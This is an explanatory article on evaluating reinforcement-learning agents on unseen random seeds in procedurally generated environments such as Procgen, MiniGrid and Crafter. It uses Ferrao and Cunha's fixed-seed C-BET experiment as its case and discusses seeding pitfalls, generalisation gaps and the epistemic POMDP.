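# Testing reinforcement-learning agents on unseen random seeds in procedurally generated environments

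## Levels, seeds and generalisation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a maze on a grid. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as an image of the screen, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a number, the reward. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, which gives each available action a probability based on what the agent has observed so far. An *episode* starts when the environment resets and ends when the agent reaches the goal, dies or runs out of time. The sum of the rewards in an episode is the *return*, and training adjusts the policy to increase the return.

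A high return in the training environment does not show that an agent has learned anything that works elsewhere. One way to test this is to train the agent in a single fixed world and then place it in other worlds generated by the same software. In *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Ferrao and Cunha (2025) pre-trained agents in one fixed-seed environment of Crafter, a survival game in the style of Minecraft, and assessed them in environments with randomised seeds. They believed this approach "sufficiently tests the agents' ability to generalize their acquired knowledge". Whether it does depends partly on what a seed is.

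For years, researchers trained agents on a game and scored them on the same game, most often in the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 titles. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) pointed out that these games had no randomness, because each started in the same state and the state and action determined what came next. An agent could therefore score well by memorising a sequence of button presses, without reacting to the screen. They proposed "sticky actions", which make the environment sometimes repeat the agent's last action instead of taking the new one. This disrupts a memorised sequence but leaves the game itself unchanged. OpenAI's post *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* compared scoring agents on their training environments to testing on the training set in supervised learning. It announced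 CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the end of the level. In the accompanying paper, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on levels they had never seen. An earlier benchmark, which used *Sonic the Hedgehog*, had also kept training and test levels separate, but it had few levels and allowed a million steps of further training at test time. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) extended the split to sixteen games under the name Procgen.

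### Building a level from a number

CoinRun and Procgen can have as many levels as needed because a program makes them. This is called *procedural generation*. A simple example is a program that makes a maze from a grid of three by three cells, with a wall between every pair of neighbours and so twelve inner walls. The program feeds a number, say 7, into a pseudorandom number generator, a routine that turns a starting number into a long stream of numbers that look random. The same starting number always gives the same stream. The program uses the stream to shuffle the list of twelve walls, then works down the list and removes a wall only if no path yet joins the cells on either side. After eight removals there is exactly one route between any two cells, and the maze is finished.

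The maze is a *level*, one concrete world, and the number 7 is its *level seed*. Running the program with 7 again removes the same eight walls. Running it with 8 changes the shuffle and usually, but not always, gives a different maze. A three-by-three grid allows only 192 such mazes, so at least two of any 193 level seeds must give the same one. A four-by-four grid allows 100,352. The method is Kruskal's algorithm, which Cobbe and colleagues used for RandomMazes, a test environment in which the side of the maze varies from 3 to 25 and the agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch around itself. Anyone can check in code that a seed reproduces its level. An example in the documentation that Cognitive AI Systems publishes for pogema, another grid environment, resets the environment with the seeds 100, 200 and 100 again, and confirms that the first and third sets of observations match exactly.

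Bamford, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *GriddlyJS*, contrast such environments with "singleton" ones, which take the same form in every episode. Four generated environments, or families of them, matter most for the fixed-seed test:

- Procgen is a set of sixteen simple video games whose generators vary the layout, the artwork and the places and times at which objects appear.
- MiniGrid, which Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Minigrid & Miniworld*, describe, is a library of small two-dimensional tile worlds in which, by default, the agent earns a reward only when it completes its mission.
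- Crafter, from Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, is a survival game on a map of 64 by 64 cells, where the agent forages, fights and makes tools, and earns most of its reward by unlocking 22 achievements.
- Craftax, from Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *Craftax*, extends Crafter to nine generated floors and 65 achievements, and comes with Craftax-Classic, a much faster rewrite of the original game.

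Levels can differ in more than their maps. Craftax shuffles the effects of its coloured potions in every episode, so a red potion may heal in one episode and harm in the next, and the agent has to drink a potion to learn its effect.

### Three kinds of chance

A level seed is only one kind of seed. A seed is the starting number from which software generates its random choices, and a reinforcement-learning experiment makes such choices in at least three places.

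| Source of chance | What it changes | What holding it fixed does |
|---|---|---|
| Level | The map, the objects, the starting positions and sometimes the rules | Every episode takes place in the same world |
| Training run | The network's initial weights and the experience it happens to collect, and so the final policy | Training again gives the same policy, if the hardware and software are also deterministic |
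| Play | The actions that the agent samples from its policy, and random events during an episode | The same policy on the same level repeats the same episode and earns the same return |

Papers often use "seed" both for the number that generates a level and for a training run. In the CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues write of 2³² "level seeds" but also report the spread of their results "across 5 seeds", meaning five complete training runs. They generated new training levels for every run in that experiment, so the spread reflects random variation in both the training and the levels. When they compared network architectures on 500 levels, all the runs used the same training set, so the spread did not include variation from the choice of levels. Matthews and colleagues ran each of their algorithms on Craftax with "10 seeds", that is, ten training runs, each of which used a great many generated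 worlds.

Fixing the seed does not always fix the level. Most of these environments follow Gymnasium, a standard programming interface, and the Farama Foundation's *Env* reference page for it advises users to pass a seed once, right after creating the environment, "and then never again". Later resets continue the same stream of random numbers, so the experimenter gets a repeatable series of different levels rather than a single repeated level. To keep a MiniGrid level the same, the experimenter must supply the level seed again at every reset, which can be done with ReseedWrapper, an add-on listed on the Farama Foundation's *Action Bonus* page. In Procgen, the user chooses a starting level and a number of levels, and setting that number to 1 leaves a single level, according to the documentation for DI-engine, a reinforcement-learning library. Crafter computes a new number for each episode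 from the initial seed and the episode count, so a fixed initial seed still produces a new world every time.

The level seed sometimes determines more than the map. In Crafter, a single seed per episode determines all the randomness in the environment, including how cows and zombies wander. In Procgen's game Chaser, the enemies make pseudorandom decisions that depend on the level seed. In these games, fixing the level seed also fixes the environment's randomness during play, so if the agent repeats its actions exactly, the same events follow. MiniGrid has no random events during play by default, but another Farama Foundation add-on can introduce them by replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one at a set probability. In each case, the remaining randomness comes from the agent and depends on its *action rule*. An agent that samples from its policy can play the same level differently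 each time, while one that always takes its most probable action will play a deterministic level the same way every time.

### Return, gap and transfer

The standard notation separates the three sources. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat a generated environment as a "contextual Markov decision process", a collection of decision problems in which a context, here the level, picks out one. The generator draws a level *c* with probability *p*(*c*) at the start of each episode, and *c* stays the same until the episode ends. *Explore-Go* (2024) uses the same framework and lists several Procgen and MiniGrid environments among those the framework describes.

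For a policy π, the expected return on one level is

V(π, c) = E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T | π, c ],

where r_t is the reward at step t, T is the last step of the episode, and E stands for the average over play randomness. Averaging over levels, with each weighted by its probability, gives the expected return in the environment as a whole:

J(π) = Σ_c p(c) · V(π, c).

V accounts for randomness during play, and the sum over *c* accounts for the choice of level. J also depends on the training run through π, because a second run of the same method produces a different policy and so a different J. J(π) therefore describes one trained agent, and a claim about the training method needs an average of J over many training runs.

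The *generalisation gap* is the mean of V(π, c) over the training levels minus its mean over *held-out levels*, which come from the same generator but were not used in training. Suppose a generator produces four levels, A to D, with equal probability, and an agent trained only on A earns on average 1.0 on A, 0.6 on B, 0.2 on C and 0.1 on D. Its mean on the held-out levels is 0.3, its gap is 0.7, and J(π), which includes A, is 0.475. The difference between J(π) and the held-out mean hardly matters with a real generator. In CoinRun, for example, 500 training levels are about one in 8.6 million of the possible level seeds. The Procgen protocol therefore tests on the full distribution without removing the training levels.

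The gap is a poor measure on its own. Kirk and colleagues note that a random policy is likely to have a gap of zero, since it does equally badly everywhere, and they recommend reporting the gap alongside test performance, never instead of it. With only one training level, A, an agent that has learned nothing can also show a gap. If A happens to be easy, even a random agent will do better on it than on the other levels.

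Protocols also differ in whether the agent keeps learning after the initial training. In *zero-shot transfer*, the researcher freezes the policy π after training and measures its performance on held-out levels. In *fine-tuning*, the agent continues training in the test environment, which produces a new policy, π′. A high J(π′) does not show how much the initial training contributed, because the agent has also practised on levels from *p*(*c*) itself. The CoinRun and Procgen protocols are zero-shot.

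All of these quantities are relative to the generator. A held-out level is new to the agent, but it still comes from *p*(*c*). No level seed makes RandomMazes produce a maze with a side of 40, for example, so such a maze has probability zero. Kirk and colleagues separate tests on levels from the training distribution from tests on a different one, as when a robot's policy moves from a simulator to the physical machine. The two kinds of test can differ greatly, as a short code sample from Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues for defining a MiniGrid world illustrates. The code makes an empty room, puts the goal in the bottom right-hand corner and places the agent at a random spot. An agent that moves right until it meets a wall, and then down until it meets another, will reach the goal on every level seed, and it can do so without having learned what a goal looks like.

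## How the fixed-seed test is run

Ferrao and Cunha tested whether a method for pre-training agents to explore would work with a newer kind of agent than its inventors had used. Their test in Crafter has two phases. During pre-training, the agent explores "a single environment (fixed seed)" and gets no reward for the game's achievements. In the task phase, it plays in environments with randomised level seeds and is rewarded for achievements, and the experimenters track its return. They believed this "sufficiently tests" generalisation, but that depends on what the agent carries over from pre-training and how much it learns afterwards. It also depends on whether the agent stayed in one level during pre-training, since fixing the seed in Crafter does not ensure this by default.

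### Pre-training an agent to explore

The method is *change-based exploration transfer*, or C-BET, which Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, designed for tasks with rare rewards. An agent that must find a key and open a door before it earns anything will seldom do so by accident. C-BET therefore starts with a period in which the agent has no task. Its only reward is an *intrinsic* one, which the training program calculates from the agent's own experience:

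r = 1 / (n(s) + n(c)).

Here s is the state that an action leads to, c is the resulting change in what the agent can observe of its surroundings, and n counts how often each has occurred. If the agent picks up a key for the first time, both counts are 1 and the reward is 0.5. If it reaches another new state through a change that has now occurred 400 times, the reward is 1/401, or about 0.0025. Because the formula adds the counts, the reward is high only when the state and the change are both rare.

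In MiniGrid, Parisi and colleagues measured change on a panorama that joins the views in all four directions, so turning on the spot does not count as a change. Images such as Crafter's must be counted differently, because almost every image would count as new if it differed by only a few pixels. Ferrao and Cunha convert each image into a short code that similar images tend to share, and count the codes.

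Since the counts only grow, the rewards would eventually shrink to almost nothing, leaving the agent little reason to prefer one policy to another. The training program therefore resets the counts to zero at random, with a probability of at most 1 − γ at each step. Here γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that sets how much the agent values later rewards. With γ = 0.99, resets happen at most once every hundred steps on average. They matter more when the agent trains on a single level, because one level has a limited number of new things to find.

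Parisi and colleagues use a small example to explain why the counts should not simply be reset at the start of each episode. An agent starts at A and can go to B or D. From B it can move back and forth between B and C indefinitely, while D is a dead end. If every episode began with fresh counts, going through B and C would always give more reward than going to D, and the agent would learn never to visit D.

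### Adding the task

After pre-training, the experimenters freeze the exploration network, f_i, and add a second network, f_e, which starts with random weights and learns from the game's own reward. Each network gives every available action a score. The agent adds the two scores and turns the sums into probabilities:

π_task = softmax(f_i + f_e).

The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each sum and divides the results by their total, so adding scores before a softmax is equivalent to multiplying probabilities and rescaling them. Suppose the frozen network alone would chop a tree with probability 0.7, walk on with probability 0.2 and drink with probability 0.1. The agent keeps these probabilities as long as f_e gives all three actions the same score. If f_e learns to score drinking 2 points above the others, the probabilities become about 0.43, 0.12 and 0.45. f_e can learn to override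 the frozen network's probabilities almost completely, but it needs to score drinking about 6.8 points above the others to make the agent drink 99% of the time.

Parisi and colleagues used C-BET with IMPALA, an algorithm in which several copies of the agent gather experience at once and a central learner updates the policy. IMPALA is *model-free*, meaning that it learns which actions pay off without learning to predict what the environment will do. Ferrao and Cunha adapted C-BET to DreamerV3, which does learn to make such predictions. DreamerV3 trains a *world model*, a network that condenses each image into an internal representation and predicts later representations and rewards, and its policy learns from imagined play inside that model. The policy sees only the representation, so the exploration network would be useless without the world model it grew up with. Ferrao and Cunha therefore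 transfer both:

π_task = softmax(f_i(w_i(x)) + f_e(w_e(x))),

where x is the current image, w_i is the world model from pre-training and w_e is a new one that learns during the task phase. Both models process every image. If pre-training really took place in one level, w_i learned to represent only what that level contained, and its representation of unfamiliar terrain may be poor.

### Settings and results

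In Crafter the two phases compare as follows.

| | Pre-training | Task phase |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Fixed seed | Randomised level seeds |
| Reward | C-BET's intrinsic reward only | Crafter's own reward |
| What learns | Exploration policy, with its world model in DreamerV3 | New task policy, with its own world model in DreamerV3 |
| Length | 1 million steps | 1 million steps |

Every 10,000 steps, the experimenters ran eight evaluation episodes and recorded the mean return from the game's own reward. The task phase included about a hundred of these evaluations. They trained each algorithm once in each environment and smoothed the published curves over 200,000 steps.

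DreamerV3 earned more reward than IMPALA throughout the task phase in Crafter, according to the 2024 thesis version of the study. But it also earned more when both algorithms learned Crafter from scratch, so its lead after pre-training may only mean that it learns the game faster. In MiniGrid, Ferrao and Cunha found that pre-training did not immediately give DreamerV3 a policy that maximised its return, and they suggest that the behaviour C-BET encourages may not suit the task there. They also concluded that C-BET can help DreamerV3 in Crafter, but they based this on agents that had no fixed-seed phase and learned from scratch with the intrinsic reward added to the game's own.

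Both the reward and the levels change between the phases. An agent could learn to explore any Crafter map thoroughly and still earn little, because it was never rewarded for achievements themselves. It could also collect some achievements by accident, since gathering wood or placing a table changes the surroundings and C-BET rewards rare changes. The return in the task phase therefore depends on both how well exploration suits the game and how well it carries over to new maps.

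The MiniGrid experiment tests transfer between two related tasks. The agents were pre-trained in DoorKey and then moved to Unlock. In DoorKey, the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a green square in the bottom right-hand corner. The key and door are always yellow, and the wall between the rooms can shift from level to level. In Unlock, the agent only has to find the key and open the door. Both the task and the layouts change, so a poor result could come from either. A good result would show that experience of one task helps with the other, but it would provide little evidence about how agents perform on new level seeds for the same task.

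### Continued learning and frozen agents

The agent keeps learning throughout the task phase, on levels of the same kind as those in the evaluation. This is fine-tuning as defined in the last section, and it is long. The phase lasts one million steps, which is the entire budget that Crafter's benchmark rules allow an agent for learning the game from scratch. A Crafter episode lasts at most 10,000 steps, so the agent practises on at least about a hundred randomised levels by the end of the phase. Its final score would mean little without the score of an agent that skipped pre-training.

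Only the earliest scores come close to measuring zero-shot transfer, and the smoothing hides them. A window of 200,000 steps covers twenty evaluations. If the mean return rose steadily from 2 to 6 over the first 200,000 steps, the average over that window would be 4, although the pre-trained agent started with a mean return of 2. How much the smoothing changes the starting value depends on whether each point is averaged with earlier scores, later scores or both.

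Even an evaluation before the first update would not cleanly measure the frozen policy, because the untrained task network f_e is already attached and its random scores disturb that policy. In one of Parisi and colleagues' MiniGrid tasks, a chain of twelve rooms, the exploration policy sometimes reached the goal by itself. Once they added f_e, the combined agent never learned the task, which they attribute to f_e's random starting weights. In that case, the score during fine-tuning understated what the exploration policy could already do.

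Testing the pre-trained agent with learning switched off and without the new network avoids both problems. Parisi and colleagues did this before they trained on any task. They took policies that had explored three MiniGrid environments and ran each for 100 episodes in ten environments, seven of them new. They recorded how often each policy reached the goal and how many new kinds of change it caused by picking up, dropping or toggling objects. C-BET's policy had some success in all ten environments. A simpler method, which rewards the agent only for reaching rarely visited states, did well mainly in familiar environments, and Parisi and colleagues concluded that it had overfitted to them.

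The C-BET experiment in Habitat, a simulator of realistic indoor scenes, is closer to the fixed-seed test. The agents explored a single apartment for 2 million steps and were then tested in seven unseen scenes without further learning. C-BET's policy visited more than twice as many distinct positions as any competing method's policy. In many of the scenes, the competing policies covered less ground than an agent acting at random, even though they had pre-trained in the same apartment as C-BET. Pre-training in one place can therefore help or hurt exploration elsewhere, depending on the method, and testing without further learning can show which. However, Habitat's scenes are not procedurally generated, so the experiment gives no estimate of performance over a distribution of levels.

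A frozen test in Crafter would need little extra work. The experimenters would save the agent at the end of pre-training, run it on a list of new level seeds and record its return. They could then fine-tune as before and report the two results separately. The frozen score would probably be low, since the agent has never been rewarded for achievements, but it would be due entirely to pre-training.

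### What a fixed seed fixes

The fixed-seed test assumes that the agent pre-trained in a single level. Whether it did depends on the software, because setting a number called "seed" has different effects in different environments.

In Procgen, two settings, start_level and num_levels, determine the range of levels. Setting start_level to 1000 and num_levels to 500 gives the level seeds from 1000 to 1499. According to PyTorch's documentation for its Procgen interface, setting num_levels to 0 means unlimited levels, so an experimenter who sets start_level to 7 and leaves num_levels at 0 will train an agent on unlimited levels rather than on level 7. The version of Procgen in EnvPool, a library for running many environments in parallel, adds a third setting, seed, which defaults to 42. Because start_level and num_levels fully determine which levels are possible, seed can affect only which of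 them come up and in what order, so changing it between training and testing does not produce held-out levels.

An experimenter cannot switch to a particular level by resetting a Procgen environment. An entrant in a Procgen competition noted this in *How are you enforcing the usage of 200 training seeds once submitted?*, a thread on the forum of the competition site AIcrowd. The entrant had to close the environment and create it again with the level count set to 1 and the starting level set to the desired number.

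MiniGrid follows Gymnasium's rule, so passing a seed once gives a repeatable series of levels, while passing the same seed at every reset gives the same level every time. If the experimenter never passes a seed, the random number generator starts from an unpredictable source such as the clock, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation, so nobody can reproduce the series.

ReseedWrapper, the add-on that keeps a MiniGrid level the same, can lead a tester to record a training score as a test score. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers* shows that it cycles through a list of level seeds, which by default contains only 0. If the tester reuses the training environment and passes a different seed at reset, the add-on issues a warning, ignores the seed and loads the old level. Another add-on in the same file, DirectionObsWrapper, gives the agent the direction of the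 goal. It accepts a seed at reset but never passes it to the environment, so the seed has no effect. It also looks up the goal's position only once, so if the goal moves in a later level, the agent gets the direction of the old position.

Many training programs run several copies of an environment at once, usually deriving a separate seed for each copy from a single seed. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.vector.sync_vector_env* turns a seed of 0 for eight copies into the seeds 0 to 7. When an episode ends, the copy resets itself without a seed and moves on to another level. A "fixed seed" therefore gives eight series of levels. Training and test levels can also overlap. If the experimenter trains on eight copies from seed 0 and tests on eight copies from seed 1, the test starts with seeds 1 to 8, seven of which were already used in training. In MiniGrid, where playing a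 level draws no random numbers by default, the later levels in those seven series also match.

Other libraries number the copies differently. In the robot simulator ManiSkill, one integer seeds the first copy and the program generates random seeds for the rest from it, as ManiSkill's *Reproducibility and Random Number Generation* explains. The experimenter can instead supply a list with one seed per copy. RLlib, a training library, combines its seed setting with the number of each worker process, according to a comment from its code in a reply to saeid93, in *How I can generate the exactly same results in the rllib?*

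### One world or many in Crafter

Crafter does not follow Gymnasium's rule. In the source code that Hafner (2021) published, the experimenter can supply a seed only when creating the environment, because the reset function does not accept one. The environment keeps a count of its episodes, and the level seed for episode number k is

level seed = hash(initial seed, k) mod (2³¹ − 1).

The hash function scrambles the two numbers into one, and "mod" takes the remainder after division, which keeps the result in range. Restarting with the same initial seed produces the same levels in the same order. Each episode uses a new level and lasts at most 10,000 steps, so pre-training for 1 million steps in one such environment takes the agent through at least 100 levels. If the agent dies after 500 steps on average, it sees about 2,000 levels.

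Experimenters who want a single level have to work around the counter. They can recreate the environment with the same initial seed before every episode, so that k is always 1, or set the counter back to 0 before each reset.

Ferrao and Cunha's description, "a single environment (fixed seed)", could mean that their agents were pre-trained on a single map that never changed, or in a single Crafter environment with a fixed initial seed, which would generate hundreds or thousands of maps. For IMPALA, it also matters how the actors were seeded, because they used a program called TorchBeast with eight actors, the copies of the agent that gather experience. If all eight had the same initial seed, each would go through the same series of levels at its own pace. If they had different seeds, there would be eight series.

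The two readings describe very different tests. If there was one map, the experiment tests whether an agent can learn anything useful from a single level. If there were thousands, the agent had already trained on a broad sample of the generator's levels. The randomised seeds in the task phase then only drew more levels from the same generator, so good performance would be much less surprising.

Sometimes the seed setting does not work as intended. In *Does env.seed change anything?*, another thread on the AIcrowd forum, users of the Minecraft environment MineRL reported opposite problems. One found that the agent always started in the same place even though they changed the seed before each reset, while another could not get the agent to start in the same place with a fixed seed. Either fault would ruin a fixed-seed test, because the first would make the test levels identical to the training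 level and the second would vary the training level without the experimenter's knowledge. A reply confirmed that the first problem was a known bug in one of the MineRL environments. A user of simglucose, a simulator of patients with diabetes, described the same bug in a GitHub issue that Lightrun reproduces. Every reset gave the same first glucose reading, about 126.63, even after the user changed the seed, unless they recreated the environment.

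### When test levels repeat training levels

Even when the seeds work as intended, a new level seed can produce an old level. Suppose a generator has M equally likely layouts and the agent has trained on n of them. A random test level is equally likely to be any of the M, so it repeats a training level with probability n/M. The expected test score is then a mixture:

(n/M) × mean return on training levels + (1 − n/M) × mean return on held-out levels.

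We assume for now that the 192 three-by-three mazes from the last section are equally likely. An agent trained on 50 of them then has a 26% chance of meeting a training maze in any one test episode. In a test of eight episodes, the chance of meeting at least one is 1 − (142/192)⁸, or 91%. If the agent's mean return is 1.0 on training mazes and 0.3 on the others, the test will give 0.48 on average, well above the 0.3 it was supposed to measure.

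Using different level seeds for training and testing does not solve this, because n counts layouts. If N training seeds each pick one of the M layouts at random, the expected number of different layouts among them is

M × [1 − (1 − 1/M)^N].

With 200 training seeds and 192 possible mazes, the agent trains on about 124 distinct mazes. Even if none of the test seeds appeared in training, 65% of the test mazes would be ones the agent had trained on. With four-by-four mazes, which have 100,352 layouts, the figure drops to about 0.2%.

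Real generators rarely make every layout equally likely, and the maze program doesn't either. The probability that a test level repeats a training layout is then the sum of p(c) over the training layouts. For a single training level drawn from the generator, the average probability is the sum of p(c)² over all layouts, which is at least 1/M. If four layouts have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, a random test level matches a random training level 52% of the time, compared with 25% if all four were equally likely. An agent trained on one level from such a generator could do well in about half of its test episodes without generalising.

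In large generators, test episodes repeat training levels by chance too rarely to matter much. The organisers of the Procgen competition planned to limit training to 200 levels in the second round. They told an entrant, the_raven_chaser, that they would set both the starting level and the number of levels to 0 for test episodes, so the test range would include the training levels. But if there were as many level seeds as in CoinRun (2³²), one of the 200 training levels would appear only about once in 21 million test episodes. Crafter's formula allows about 2.1 billion level seeds, so a single training level would reappear about once in 2.1 billion test episodes.

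In Crafter, reusing the training seed is a greater danger than repeating a level by chance. If the program creates its evaluation environment with the same initial seed as the training environment, evaluation episode 1 uses the same level as training episode 1, and so on. If it also creates a new evaluation environment every 10,000 steps and runs eight episodes each time, every evaluation uses the same eight training levels. The n/M formula does not apply, because the test levels are not drawn at random.

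### Comparing the starting states

An experimenter can catch most of these problems by saving the initial state of every pre-training and test episode and comparing them. If pre-training used only one level, all of its episodes should start in the same state. In a test on held-out levels from a large generator, nearly every episode should start in a different state, and none of these states should match one from pre-training.

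The comparison should cover the whole level, because the agent's first image may show only a small part of it. In Crafter, the player always starts at the centre of the map and sees 63 of its 4,096 cells, so two different maps can look alike at first. After each step, the environment also returns an array called semantic, which records what is in every cell, so the experimenter can make the player do nothing for one step and compare the arrays. In MiniGrid, an add-on called FullyObsWrapper gives the contents of the entire grid and the agent's position and direction.

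To find out whether the seed also fixes random events during play, the experimenter can repeat one list of actions on the same level and compare the observations step by step. Crafter adds grain to the image at night, using random numbers from the same stream that moves the animals and monsters. If the program draws one extra image at night, perhaps for a video, the creatures will behave differently from then on, even though the level and the actions are the same.

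A few lines of code can check Crafter's default behaviour. An environment created with an initial seed of 7 and reset twice should produce two different maps. A second environment created with the same seed should produce the same map on its first reset as the first environment did. With a log of the starting maps from Ferrao and Cunha's pre-training, a reader could tell whether their agents had learned from one level or from thousands.

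## What agents learn from one level and from many

An agent that trains on a single level gets no evidence about which features of that level recur in others. Very different ways of playing can earn the same return on that level, and the reward does not favour the one that would also work elsewhere. It therefore matters whether Ferrao and Cunha's agents explored one Crafter map or thousands.

### Three policies with the same score

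In the three-by-three mazes from the first section, the agent starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the bottom right. In the training maze, the route is right, down, down, right, and coloured tiles happen to lie where it turns. One agent memorises the four moves, and another uses the tiles to decide where to turn. A third looks for gaps in the walls and works out a route. All three reach the goal in four moves and earn the same reward.

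Only the agent that reads the walls reaches the goal in every maze. The four memorised moves reach it in 24 of the other 191 layouts, because the same passages happen to be open there. Steering by tiles works wherever the generator puts tiles at the turns, but it may not do so in any other maze.

An agent can still memorise a level when randomness is added. Sticky actions, which sometimes repeat the agent's last move, would disrupt a fixed list of moves, but an agent that has memorised the right action for every position can recover whenever it strays. In the CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues cite earlier experiments on grid mazes in which sticky actions often failed to prevent overfitting.

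More training levels help, probably because they rule out shortcuts that work on only some levels. A shortcut that works on a fraction q of all levels works on all of n randomly drawn training levels with probability qⁿ. If it works on 90% of levels, it has a 35% chance of working on all of ten training levels and a 0.003% chance of working on all of a hundred. Even a hundred levels may not be enough, however, because an agent that can recognise each level from its first image can store a separate answer for every one and earn full reward however large n is. Network size and training length limit this strategy, so the number of levels needed to make memorisation impractical has to come from experiments.

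### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) formalized this problem in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. Their opening example is a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a new zoo. It can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map that always marks the right enclosure. In the training zoos the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. In new zoos it will misread some maps, and if it finds the otters less than 95% of the time, peeking would have been better.

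The map contains all the information the robot needs, so the task would usually be called fully observed. But a robot that has seen only a few maps has not learned to read a new one, so the otters' location is in effect hidden from it. Ghosh and colleagues model this as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the whole state. They call it an *epistemic POMDP* because the agent's own lack of knowledge hides the state.

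Let D be everything that the training levels could reveal, and let M be a candidate environment, complete with all its levels, that is consistent with D. The agent's prior beliefs and D together give each candidate a probability P(M | D). An episode of the epistemic POMDP begins with a random draw of M from these probabilities. The agent then acts in M until the episode ends, and sees the usual observations but not which M it is in. If the prior is right, the expected return of a policy π in the real environment, given D, equals its return in this POMDP:

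J_PO(π) = Σ_M P(M | D) · J_M(π).

A single training level rules out few possible environments. If the training maze has coloured tiles at its turns, the tiles might mark turns in every level or they might be decoration. A good policy has to do reasonably well in both cases. Standard training maximises return on the training level without accounting for this uncertainty.

Ghosh and colleagues turned image classification into a small game to show how an agent can fail on examples it was not trained on. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses what it is. A correct guess ends the episode, while a wrong one loses a point and the agent must guess again. They trained an agent with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action. On an unfamiliar picture, this agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess at every step. They also tested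 a variant that guessed at random after a first mistake and another that tried its next-best guess each time. Both did as well as the DQN agent on the training pictures and better on new ones.

Suppose the evidence makes a picture 64% likely to be a shirt and 36% likely to be a coat, and the episode stops after 100 guesses. An agent that always answers "shirt" loses 100 points in 36% of such episodes, for a mean return of −36. An agent that guesses "shirt" and then "coat" has a mean return of −0.36. An agent with no memory of its earlier guesses should guess at random, and Ghosh and colleagues show that it does best by choosing each label with probability proportional to the square root of the chance that the label is correct. In this example, it should guess "shirt" 57% of the time, for a mean return of about −0.96. On training pictures, the agent knows the label, so it loses no points by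 always giving the same answer.

In general, the best policy for new levels uses memory, and the best policy without memory often randomizes its actions. The best policy can even take actions that are suboptimal in every candidate environment, as peeking is in every zoo. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a policy that is optimal in one candidate can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy for new levels. So can a policy trained with a generic bonus for randomness, since the right amount of randomness depends on what the agent does not know. The proofs do not establish how large the loss is in a typical game.

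Ghosh and colleagues trained agents on 50 levels of Procgen's Maze with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used model-free algorithm. As training went on, the agents' return on new mazes fell, ending below that of the random policy they started with. Ghosh and colleagues' alternative, LEEP, trains four policies on different random samples of the training levels, penalises them for disagreeing, and combines them so that an action favoured by any one of them stays likely. LEEP avoided the decline, and with 200 training levels it beat PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it on BigFish.

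### Counting levels, 2019 to 2021

Most of the experiments on the number of training levels are old and used the algorithms of their time. The CoinRun paper has the most detailed figures. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents for the same number of steps on sets of levels of different sizes, then froze the agents and scored them, averaging each CoinRun score over 10,000 episodes. The table gives some of their results for CoinRun, RandomMazes, and CoinRun-Platforms, a harder game with several coins per level. Scores are the percentage of levels solved for CoinRun and RandomMazes, and the mean return for CoinRun-Platforms.

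| Environment | Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| CoinRun | 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| CoinRun | 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| CoinRun | 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| RandomMazes | 1,000 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| RandomMazes | 16,000 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| RandomMazes | 128,000 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| CoinRun-Platforms | 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| CoinRun-Platforms | 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
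| CoinRun-Platforms | Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

An almost perfect training score is weak evidence of how well an agent will do on new levels. In CoinRun, agents trained on 100 levels did slightly better on their training levels than agents trained on 16,000 did on theirs, but they failed on a third of new levels. The number of training levels an agent needs to do well on new ones also depends on the game and the network. The CoinRun figures in the table come from a fairly deep network. A simpler network did about as well on new levels after training on 100 levels, but after training on 4,000 it scored only 78% on new levels, compared with 96% for the deeper network.

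Cobbe and colleagues also tried several ways to reduce overfitting in agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels. Making the agent or the environment behave more randomly during training helped more than standard techniques such as penalising large weights or masking parts of the image. This fits the analysis by Ghosh and colleagues, in which an agent without memory does best on an unfamiliar level by acting somewhat randomly.

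The Procgen paper extended the comparison to sixteen games and to training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Cobbe and colleagues found strong overfitting to small sets in almost every game, and agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many games, once the set was large enough, adding levels also raised the score on the training levels, as in the last two rows of the table. An agent that only memorised should find a larger set harder. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to the mix of easy and hard levels, which lets an agent learn a skill on the easy ones and apply it to the hard ones.

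An agent that trains on a single level may never find a reward. For eight of the games, Cobbe and colleagues picked one level each in which random play almost never finds a reward. Agents that trained only on that level had a mean return of 0 after 200 million steps. They never succeeded, so they had no solution to memorise. Pre-training with an intrinsic reward, as in C-BET, avoids this failure.

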